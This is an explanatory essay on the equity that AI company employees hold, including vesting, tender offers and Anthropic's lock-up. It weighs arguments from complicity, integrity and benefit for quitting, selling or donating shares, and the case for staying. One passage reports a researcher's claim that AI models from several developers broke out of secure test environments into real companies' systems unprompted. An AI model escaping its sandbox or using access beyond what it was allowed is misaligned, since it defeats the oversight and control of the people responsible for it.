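# Personal financial stakes and individual responsibility among people who build AI

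## What people who build AI own, and what they say about its dangers

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, pay their employees partly in shares. An employee has a stake in the company if they own shares, options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) or anything else whose value moves with the company's. At the leading companies, these stakes can be worth millions of dollars. Many of the same employees say publicly that the technology they are building could kill everyone. Researchers call this an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People disagree about what these employees should do. Some think anyone who believes the warning should give up their stake. Others think such people should stay in their jobs and keep it, or keep it in order to give the money away. Sceptics suspect the warnings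 are a kind of advertising, and others think personal choices matter little compared with rules that bind every company.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research into how to train AI models, most of it at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes the long post on X in which he announced his resignation. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff did not grasp what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff did, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful as they were.

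Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and that employees there had to stay six months before they owned any stock. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. Mills contrasted him with earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock in hand. The headline called Coxon a whistleblower who "gave up his equity". This was accurate for Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also criticised.

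On November 9 Coxon discussed his views with the political scientist Rob Reich before about 200 people at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, where Reich works. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reports that Coxon put much of the blame on money. He said that the companies, as financial entities, want to go as fast as possible and "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep worried employees from walking out. He also said that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, two advisers he held responsible for President Trump's light regulation of AI, "only say things that benefit their stock price". He wanted governments to limit the training of new models to 5% of AI computing power, with an international agency checking the chips.

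Coxon does fairly well by the standard he applied to Huang and Sacks. A cap like that would more likely lower the value of OpenAI's shares than raise it, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. Readers may still ask why he owns shares in a company he thinks is gambling with people's lives. The answer depends partly on what owners of such shares can do with them, which is less than one might think.

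### How employees come to own shares

A new employee typically receives a grant, which is a promise of a certain number of shares or options. The grant then vests, meaning that ownership passes to the employee gradually. The vesting schedule usually starts with a cliff, a minimum time at the company before anything vests. According to Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, startups usually set the cliff at one year, after which the first 25% of the grant vests at once. Under those terms, someone who leaves after eleven months gets none of the grant.

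AI companies competing for the same few engineers have been shortening the vesting cliff, the time employees must work before any of their equity vests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping the cliff altogether. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change that summer, according to the same article. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, explained to staff that the company wanted new hires to take more risks.

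These vesting rules greatly affect how a resignation looks from outside. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He told Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, that he had about $700,000 in shares. Under the twelve-month cliff that OpenAI used until April 2025, he would have left with none. If Anthropic had dropped its cliff as OpenAI did, Coxon would have left after four months with some Anthropic stock, and there would have been no headline about equity he gave up, even though his beliefs and conduct would have been the same.

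Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000. That comes to about $6 billion for the year. Sam Altman, who runs the company, was an exception, with no shares and a salary of $76,000.

A company's shares are hard to sell until it lists on a stock exchange. The main way to sell them before then is a tender offer, in which investors buy from employees and other existing holders at a set price. In OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer, about 600 employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 36氪. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 sold an average of about $8.3 million each. Only people who had held their shares for two years could take part.

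Anthropic followed in 2026. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports that outside investors would buy $5–6 billion of stock from current and former employees who had worked there for at least a year. According to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), staff at the two companies had cashed out about $14 billion by June. Many Anthropic employees kept their shares because they expected the price to rise, according to ValueTheMarkets' *OpenAI and Anthropic Enable $14 Billion Employee Liquidity Through Tender Offers*. They have done well so far, as the company's valuation at its November listing was about four times the tender valuation, although newly issued shares account for some of the difference.

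Ho, by contrast, wanted to sell but legally could not until OpenAI had listed and a further waiting period had passed. His complaint was about the price and had nothing to do with extinction. The day after leaving, he advised former colleagues who were eligible for a tender offer to take the cash, because he thought it more plausible that the company's valuation would halve after a listing than that it would double.

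The waiting period is called a lock-up. Before a listing, insiders promise the banks running it that they will not sell for a while, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. In *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's model wording for this part of a prospectus, directors, executives and the holders of nearly all the stock agree not to sell for 180 days without consent.

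Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for its listing on November 18, 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the stock opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed that day at $97.17, and closed at $87.64 on November 23. An employee with 10,000 shares would have seen their value on paper go from $830,000 to $1,115,000 and then to $876,400 in less than a week. Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, and the seven founders face one of up to 365 days, with earlier release possible after certain quarterly results.

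"Up to" matters here, because the lock-up opens in stages. On the first day of trading, directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares, as MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found in the prospectus. There was a ceiling, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) gives as 10% of everything the group held under lock-up. The dates after that, which cover other holders' stock too, look like this in MarketWatch's account:

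| Date | Shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | up to 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | up to 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | about 1.7 billion |

Canelakes notes that many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so one who decided in early December 2026 to give up a whole stake could not have done so. Anyone who infers a motive from someone's still owning shares should first check whether that person could have sold or donated them.

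### What the same people say about the danger

Leaders of AI companies have warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence, called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and several co-founders of OpenAI and xAI. The statement gave no probability or date, so a signatory could fully agree with it and still think the chance of extinction was very small.

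Serving employees were much more specific in September 2026. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his public reply to Coxon's post: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to get one.

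Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, added in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Nolan also reports that Marks said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors would develop the technology first. Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". As evidence, he cited models from more than one developer that had recently broken out of secure test environments and into the systems of real companies, without anyone asking them to.

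Hubinger's 10% is one expert's judgement, and Axios, while urging readers to take the warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise". But the figure is not unusual. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger and Marks were also not the only people in the industry to raise concerns. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, the ones that train the most capable models, had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

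This happened while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics quickly connected the two. A simpler question to answer before judging anyone's sincerity is how a person can hold this belief and still find the shares attractive.

Suppose an employee has 10,000 Anthropic shares at $83, worth $830,000, and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before the shares can be of any use. (The numbers in this example are invented, except for the listing price and Hubinger's 10%.) In money alone, the holding is worth 90% of $830,000 to the employee, or $747,000. Now suppose the company can take a step that raises its share price by 20% and the chance of extinction from 10% to 11%. The holding would then be worth 89% of $996,000, or about $886,000. The employee would be about $139,000 better off on paper from a step that adds one percentage point to the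 chance of everyone dying. A price rise of just over 1% would have been enough to break even.

A share pays out only in futures where its owner is alive to collect. Extinction can cost a shareholder no more than the value of the shares, which is tiny next to what everyone else loses. So it's consistent to believe Hubinger's number and hold the stock, and holding the stock is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe the number. That limited loss is also why financial stakes are a worry, since something other than the portfolio has to restrain this employee. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*, makes a related point about whole companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to limit shareholders' power so that profit would not override their missions. The chapter argues that both will probably drift toward profit anyway, because they depend on "superstakeholders",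 its term for those to whom they have given large claims on future profits.

### Quitting, forfeiting, selling, donating and disclosing

People who say a worried employee should "give up the money" can mean several things, which have quite different effects on the employee's income, incentives and influence.

Quitting ends the salary and stops any further vesting. It does not normally affect shares that have already vested, although until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements put even those at risk. A person can therefore resign in protest and still grow richer every time the company's valuation rises, as Ho would and as Coxon would through OpenAI. But the person certainly loses access to unreleased models and internal meetings, along with the chance to object before a decision is made. They can speak more freely outside, though an audience does not guarantee an effect. Coxon's post drew more than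 115 million views, and two months later he told the Stanford audience that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

Forfeiting means giving up shares, or the right to them, without being paid. Employees automatically forfeit unvested shares when they leave, so this isn't a separate decision from quitting, and the amount they lose depends on the day they quit. At OpenAI's 2025 average, two-thirds of a year's stock would be worth a million dollars. Forfeiting shares completely removes the incentive they created, which is what Coxon meant when he said he had nothing left to gain from Anthropic's valuation. It also gives a speaker some credibility, because it is costly and hard to fake. Nobody receives the money, but the company has fewer shares to hand out, which makes every remaining holder very slightly better off.

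Selling shares is the act most often mistaken for a sacrifice. The seller gives up future gains in exchange for today's price, and Ho recommended it to his colleagues purely as a good trade. The sold shares no longer tie the seller to the company's fortunes, and the seller can keep the job with all its access. But an employee who stays keeps vesting, so someone who sells everything in a tender offer in April has a new stake by summer. To be free of the incentive while staying, an employee would have to sell at every opportunity or arrange to be paid only in cash. Altman's position in early 2026 shows that someone can run an AI company without owning shares in it, though few people can set their own terms.

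Donating shares moves wealth from the owner to a charity, but the effect on the owner's incentives depends on how the gift is made. If the charity sells the shares at once, they no longer give the donor a reason to care about the price. The shares may instead sit in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that takes irrevocable gifts now and pays charities later on the donor's advice. The donor no longer profits personally from those shares, but the budget for the donor's favourite causes still rises and falls with the company. A pledge alone changes less than either kind of gift. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, in a filing that describes such promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they own the shares until they act on those promises. Donors keep whatever influence their jobs give them, and may gain some over the groups they fund.

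The last option is to keep the shares and say so. Disclosure lets listeners discount what the speaker says, though it doesn't change the speaker's income or incentives. The details matter a great deal here. Ho's disclosure was unusually complete. He gave the amount, said that he couldn't sell, and argued that the shares were overpriced, which if anything hurt him. A listener learns much less from "I own some shares," which could mean a few thousand dollars or most of someone's wealth.

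These acts have little to do with the power that comes with owning shares. Ho's $700,000 is less than a millionth of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation that 36氪 reports, far too little to sway a shareholder vote. An ordinary employee's influence comes from their work, their reputation among colleagues, and their credibility with outsiders.

Coxon has done three of the five. He quit both companies, forfeited his unvested Anthropic grant, and told a reporter that he still held OpenAI stock. If his OpenAI shares have the same restrictions as Ho's, he can't sell them until after OpenAI goes public, which it had not done by October 2026. He might still be able to promise them to a charity or return them without payment.

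## The case for giving up the stake

People who think Coxon's former colleagues should give up their shares, as he did at Anthropic, can make three arguments. The first is about taking part in a wrong, the second about acting on one's own convictions, and the third about keeping money that a wrong produced. These arguments support different actions, and only the third is mainly about shares.

All three assume that it is wrong to build advanced AI now, given the danger that people like Hubinger see in it. Many employees of AI companies reject that assumption, but granting it first makes it easier to see what follows from it.

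### Taking part in a wrong

An employee who worries about the work can say that the company would carry on without them. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher at Berkeley, set out to answer this kind of defence in his book *Complicity*. Most people assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave, describes a case where this assumption fails. In the Second World War, about 8,000 Allied airmen in 1,000 planes firebombed Dresden and probably killed 35,000 civilians. A raid with 999 planes would have killed as many, so each airman could truthfully say that he made no difference, and if that excused them all, nobody would be accountable for the deaths.

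Kutz answers that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make", even if they don't share the group's aims. Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, gives the example of an employee who cares only about her own job and salary but still takes part in what the company does, because her work helps it reach its goals. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who wishes nobody were racing to build superintelligence takes part in the race if their work helps their company release its next model.

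This kind of accountability is milder than guilt for killing. According to the account of Kutz's talk, no one should accuse an individual airman of homicide. But each airman owed something that a man at home in Iowa did not, such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war.

The claim that one employee's work changes nothing is also doubtful. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Lawford-Smith discusses shops that reorder a product only after selling 100 units. Most purchases have no effect on the factory, but one in a hundred triggers a whole new order. Buyers can't tell which purchase that will be, so they have to consider the average effect.

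The same approach gives an uncomfortable result for AI. Suppose, using an invented number, that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Divided equally, that is 0.00025 of a percentage point per employee, or 20,000 expected deaths each in a world of about eight billion people. The true figure could be close to zero if someone equally good would quickly take the job, and it could be negative if the employee makes the company safer. But having only a tiny part in the harm is not much of a defence when the possible harm is this large.

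Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin are stricter than Kutz about what counts as complicity. In their summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to someone else's wrong. They also think it comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, stress that some ways of being mixed up in wrongdoing are worse than others. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their measure of blame as a formula:

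blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the person acted freely, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong. Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Contribution depends on things like how essential the person's part was, how close it was to the harm and whether they could reverse it. Shared purpose is how far the person wants what the wrongdoer wants.

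Suppose, using invented scores from 0 to 1, that the company's wrong scores 1 for badness and two of its researchers each score 0.9 for responsibility. One designs new models, wants the company to win the race, and scores 0.3 for contribution and 0.5 for shared purpose, which gives 0.27 + 0.45, or 0.72. The other works on safety, hates the race, and scores 0.1 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose, which gives 0.09.

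The formula has no term for money, so either researcher could sell every share and keep almost the same score. Selling could at most weaken the shared purpose a little, since the seller would no longer hope for a higher share price. Quitting, unlike selling, ends the contribution, although the person's past work may remain useful to the company. Because knowledge increases responsibility, the formula also assigns more of it to employees who have thought carefully about the danger than to colleagues who really don't know about it. Those colleagues escape blame only if they had no reason to know.

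Kutz thinks owning shares is a form of participation too. His opening examples of how people become connected to wrongs include owning stock in a company that does business in a repressive country. His chapter on shareholders, *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (Kutz, 2010), begins "Participation means implication." According to Smith, he would make shareholders pay without limit for any damage the company could not repair. Smith disagrees. She looks at how investors acquire shares and why they choose them, and finds no intention to take part in what a particular company does. She thinks investors participate in the stock market as a whole.

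Smith's objection is much weaker for employees, who help with the company's work every day and got their shares as pay for it. So the complicity argument mainly gives them a reason to quit, though it also gives them some reason to sell. But if owning the shares is wrong, the seller needs someone else to start doing wrong by buying them. Philosophers noticed this problem when universities were deciding whether to sell their South African investments under apartheid. Donating the shares has the same problem if the charity keeps or sells them, but forfeiting them avoids it.

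### Acting on one's own convictions

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a chemist called George for his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished his doctorate, has poor health and small children, and can't find work. An older colleague offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

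Marks's point about Anthropic's less responsible competitors has the same form.

A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams disagreed. He wrote that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and that utilitarianism leaves this idea out. A utilitarian counts George's opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among many, which he should set aside whenever other people's preferences outweigh it. But George may have built his life around that opposition. If he has to drop it because a keener chemist is available, the keener chemist's plans determine what George does. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and their deepest commitments.

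This argument implies that George should not take the job, and that an AI researcher with similar convictions should quit or never join. George has no shares, so the example doesn't directly apply to shares. But a researcher who quits because they oppose the company's work, and who still owns shares, might well dislike hoping that the company prospers. Selling the shares at full price would solve that problem.

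The integrity argument depends on what the person is committed to. George opposes the weapons themselves, whereas many safety researchers want advanced AI to exist and to go well. For them, a job at Anthropic may be the best way to act on their convictions. An outsider can accuse a researcher of complicity, but integrity is a poor argument to use on other people because only the researcher can say which commitments they would betray by staying.

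Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, seems to have had something like this in mind when he resigned in February 2026. In his letter to colleagues, he described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). But he gave no specific reason for leaving, so his case is only suggestive.

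### Keeping the money

Someone who inherits a painting and then discovers that their grandfather stole it has done nothing wrong, but they still have a reason to give it back. The benefit argument applies the same idea to shares. Smith thinks ordinary shareholders are responsible only for what they gained from a company's wrongdoing, not for the wrongdoing itself. Lawford-Smith also treats benefiting from an injustice as a source of responsibility separate from complicity in it. An office cook at an AI company, who has no influence over its models, could therefore have a reason to give away shares that have made the cook rich.

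Quitting does not meet this demand, and selling only turns the gain into cash. On this view, Ho's advice to his former colleagues to sell while the price was high would be wrong. Forfeiting gets rid of the gain but passes it to the other shareholders. Donating meets the demand best, whether or not the donor stays in the job.

Deciding who should get the money is harder. A stolen painting can go back to its owner, but an AI company that risks human extinction endangers everyone, and if the worst happens there will be nobody left to compensate. Smith says that shareholders who benefit from a wrong become accountable for putting it right. Here they would have to do that before any disaster, probably by paying for work that makes it less likely.

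The argument may also apply to salary, since a high salary from the same company is a gain from the same activity. One reasonable limit is to count only pay above what the person could have earned elsewhere. In another invented example, an engineer makes $2 million a year in salary and stock at an AI company and could have made $400,000 at a bank. The engineer's gain from AI is then $1.6 million a year. On this version, an employee who gives away all their stock but keeps an unusually large salary has done only part of what the argument requires.

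### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known scientist to quit a dangerous project on principle. He joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using his.

*Rotblat Account* describes how Rotblat lost faith in this reason. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany at the time, and Rotblat felt that this purpose betrayed an ally. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

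The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that it included invented conversations, and the chief admitted that it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York and was never recovered. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

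Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not stop the bomb or noticeably slow it down. The United States tested one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He could hardly have persuaded others to follow him, because he wasn't allowed to give his reasons.

Leaving the Manhattan Project in 1944 changed Rotblat's own life a great deal. He switched to medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how people would use his work. He spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed how to reduce the danger. He and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Not all of this can be credited to his decision to leave, because some of the scientists he met at Pugwash had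 stayed on the project and could still campaign against the bomb afterwards.

For people at AI companies, the most useful part of the story may be how Rotblat's colleagues reacted when the German threat disappeared. Many of them had also joined because of Germany, but they found new reasons to continue the same work. Rotblat says the most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. A researcher who joined Anthropic because its rivals were less careful could write down what evidence would show that this reason no longer held, and check for it every year or so.

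Rotblat had no shares to give up, so he is a precedent for quitting, but we can learn little from him about financial stakes. He was also modest about his example, writing forty years later that he could not guarantee he would behave any differently in a similar situation.

### AI researchers who gave up shares

Few AI researchers are publicly known to have given up shares on principle. Besides Coxon, the most famous is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing his vested shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. Dan Hendrycks is a less dramatic but clearer example of how someone can give up a stake and keep working.

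Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2024 he was closely associated with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and owned part of Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for finding risks in AI models. Fortune (2024) reported that critics called this a conflict of interest because the bill would require AI companies to use auditing tools.

Gray Swan (2024) replied in July that it had no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. It nevertheless announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The announcement did not specify the stake's value or whether he would sell, donate or return it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

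Hendrycks has a similar arrangement with Musk's company xAI, which he advises on safety. He told Time that he had no equity there and took a salary of $1 a year, again to avoid conflicts of interest. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) describes the same terms in April 2025. Nobody can say how much money he gave up, since that depends on what xAI would have offered.

Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan so that people could trust his advice on the bill. None of the three arguments explains that decision. He didn't think Gray Swan was doing anything wrong, and he kept helping it without pay. If he had thought xAI's work was wrong, giving up his pay there would have dealt with the benefit argument, but he would still have been contributing to the work.

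### Is it too much to ask?

Giving up a stake can cost millions of dollars. The lock-up also stops many Anthropic employees from donating most of their shares for now, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But they could commit now to donating the shares once they can.

In Lepora and Goodin's framework, hardship can reduce blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but bears no blame, because they had no real choice. An engineer who will lose their job for refusing to help build an oppressive system has more choice than the teller, and an AI researcher with several job offers has more still. George was much worse off than such a researcher, and Williams still thought it would be wrong to tell him he had to take the job. Hardship is therefore a fair excuse for some people, but a weak one for researchers who are already rich or could easily earn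 a good living elsewhere. The benefit argument is also less demanding than it looks, because someone who gives away their shares can keep their job and an ordinary salary.

A better version of this objection is that the complicity argument condemns too many people. If owning shares is enough to make someone complicit, then the millions of ordinary savers who own small stakes in AI companies through pension funds are complicit too. Kutz seems willing to accept something like this. Lepora and Goodin can avoid it, because a saver who contributes almost nothing and knows little about what the fund owns would score close to zero. This makes their version of the argument more plausible, but it also means that blame depends more on the work people do than on the shares they own.

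### Are clean hands worth anything to anyone else?

Another objection is that people who walk away avoid doing wrong themselves but leave everyone else in the same danger. Williams considered this objection using a second example. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to release the rest if Jim shoots one of them himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. A refusal might look like what Williams called "self-indulgent squeamishness".

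Williams replied that Jim's horror at the offer expresses his belief that killing the villager would be wrong. Calling it squeamishness treats it as an unpleasant feeling he should get over, which assumes that the belief is false. But Williams admitted that Jim should probably shoot. He thought George's case was different, and suggested that one reason might be that the people at risk in Jim's case are real and standing in front of him.

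AI researchers fall somewhere between George and Jim. Someone who speeds up the training of new models, and whom the company could replace within a month, is closer to George. Someone who honestly believes that their safety work makes extinction less likely, and that nobody else would do it as well, is closer to Jim. If that person quits to avoid being complicit, other people may die as a result.

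This is a serious objection to quitting, but it barely applies to donating. A safety researcher who gives away their shares and stays in the job does the same work as before, so the donation makes nobody less safe.

### What if the company makes the world safer?

Many employees would reject the assumption behind all three arguments. Suppose they think the chance of extinction from AI is 10% with Anthropic in the race and would be 12% without it (both numbers are invented). On that view, Anthropic lowers the risk and its employees help protect people. They might compare themselves to the staff of a vaccine company. A vaccine may kill a few people through rare side effects but save many more, and hardly anyone thinks the company's employees should give back their shares.

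If the comparison is right, the case for giving up the stake mostly fails, because there is no wrong to be complicit in and no tainted gain to give away. Integrity could still lead someone to leave, but only if they personally could not bear to do the work.

A company can lower the overall risk and still do something wrong. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid organisations that have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. They think the organisations may be right to do it, because letting people starve would be worse. But they insist that helping the warlord is still wrong, and that it is better to admit this than to plead pure intentions.

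If an aid worker took a commission on the warlord's supplies, the need to feed people would justify delivering the supplies but not taking the commission. In the same way, an employee who thinks Anthropic is the lesser evil has a good reason to work there but not a good reason to get rich from it. Anthropic may need to offer shares to attract talented people, but any of those people can still give the shares away.

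A lot depends on whether Anthropic is more like the vaccine company or the aid organisation. Employees who have spoken publicly tend to describe something closer to the aid organisation. Marks, for example, cited commercial pressure and worse rivals, which vaccine makers don't usually mention when explaining their work.

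## The case for staying inside and keeping the stake

Employees who stay at AI companies often agree with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger and Marks, who were working at Anthropic at the time, confirmed much of what he said. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, went nearly as far. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and notes that he then published a plan to keep building. These people disagree with Coxon about what someone who believes the warning should do next.

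Hubinger and Marks said little about that in their replies to Coxon. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best. Marks explained why companies carry on, which isn't quite a reason for any one researcher to help them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work, gives the fullest defence of working at such a company. He left in November 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model Claude should think and behave.

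*Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is as gloomy as anything Coxon has written. Carlsmith puts the probability of AI "destroying the entire future of the human species" in double digits, and says Anthropic could be the company that does it. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk. The only good excuse he sees for trying is that someone else will do it anyway. He would like governments and companies to agree that nobody builds it until they understand much better how to do so safely.

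He joined because he thought this job might be the best way for him to help. It suited his background, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wanted to see how they work. He was not sure he was right. He gives some weight to the objection that a catastrophe would probably come from an AI that ignores its instructions, in which case writing better instructions won't help much. But he thinks it is right for at least some safety researchers, such as Hubinger, to work at Anthropic.

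Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies what happens inside AI models. He has publicly supported giving the world a way to slow AI down, because companies have every incentive to go as fast as they can. His career also suggests that senior researchers can have influence through the people they mentor. In a September 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, the interviewer said that he had mentored about 50 people in four years and that seven of them were doing important work at frontier companies. He might have mentored just as many from a university, though perhaps fewer of them would have had his contacts.

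Coxon has found life outside harder than he hoped, and in November he worried that he hadn't had enough effect. When Reich asked what careers advice he would give students, he said that technically minded ones had about a year to contribute at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over its own development. Grayson quotes him as saying "You've got a year to add something," after which everything would come down to politics. His answer is surprising from someone who quit both companies, but he may have been describing the students' options rather than recommending one. He can also doubt that his resignation achieved much without thinking it was a mistake.

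### How much difference one employee makes

Arguments for staying usually depend on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if this person didn't. It is easy to overstate a person's effect by counting all of their work, including any that someone else would have done.

If a safety researcher whose work makes extinction less likely leaves, the company will hire someone else whose work will also make it less likely. The effect of her own research is therefore only the difference between what she and her replacement would achieve. She may also influence colleagues in ways her replacement would not, for example by persuading them to run another test, and that is a further reason for her to stay.

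Against this, her work may bring dangerous AI closer. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that this happens in several ways. Methods for controlling a model also make it a better product. Research into dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. A company that looks serious about safety also finds it easier to recruit idealistic people, some of whom will work on making models more powerful. Here too, only the difference from the next hire matters. So:

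effect of staying = (her safety work − the next hire's) + her extra influence − (her speed-up − the next hire's)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one point is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction, or about 8,000 lives saved on average in a world of eight billion people. Her safety work is worth 10 points, and the next hire's would be worth 7. Her extra influence on colleagues is worth 2. She is also the better engineer, so her work does 6 points of harm by speeding up dangerous development, while the next hire's would do 2. Staying is then worth 3 + 2 − 4, or +1 point.

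Now suppose her colleagues listen to her but do what they were going to do anyway. Her extra influence is zero, so staying is worth 3 + 0 − 4, or −1 point. Her work is the same, but by staying she now makes extinction slightly more likely. She would have great trouble telling which of these situations she was in.

Even +1 may not justify staying. If she could do 3 points' worth of good at a university or in government, she should go there. Carlsmith says much of his own uncertainty is about this, and that finding better work elsewhere is the most likely reason he would leave. He also worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent, and admits he is adding to the problem.

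The calculation looks different for people like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. If such a researcher speeds up dangerous development by 20 points and the next hire would speed it up by 19, quitting prevents only one point of harm. This is the "it's happening anyway" excuse that Coxon urged his former colleagues not to use, and it can be partly true. But safety researchers who use it to excuse the harm they do should also apply it to the good they do. If the company can easily replace someone who speeds up its work, it can probably replace someone who makes that work safer. Anyone who thinks that only the harm would happen without them needs a reason, such as a shortage of good alignment researchers.

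People at AI companies are probably harder to replace than they tell themselves when they feel guilty. OpenAI probably would not pay its staff an average of $1.5 million a year in stock if it thought the next applicant was just as good. The argument that someone else would do the job also works for only one person at a time. If 500 researchers left in the same month, the company could not find 500 equally good replacements, and each departure would matter more because of the others. Coxon thinks companies talk about slowing down at all because they fear such an exodus.

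### Whether a careful company makes its rivals safer

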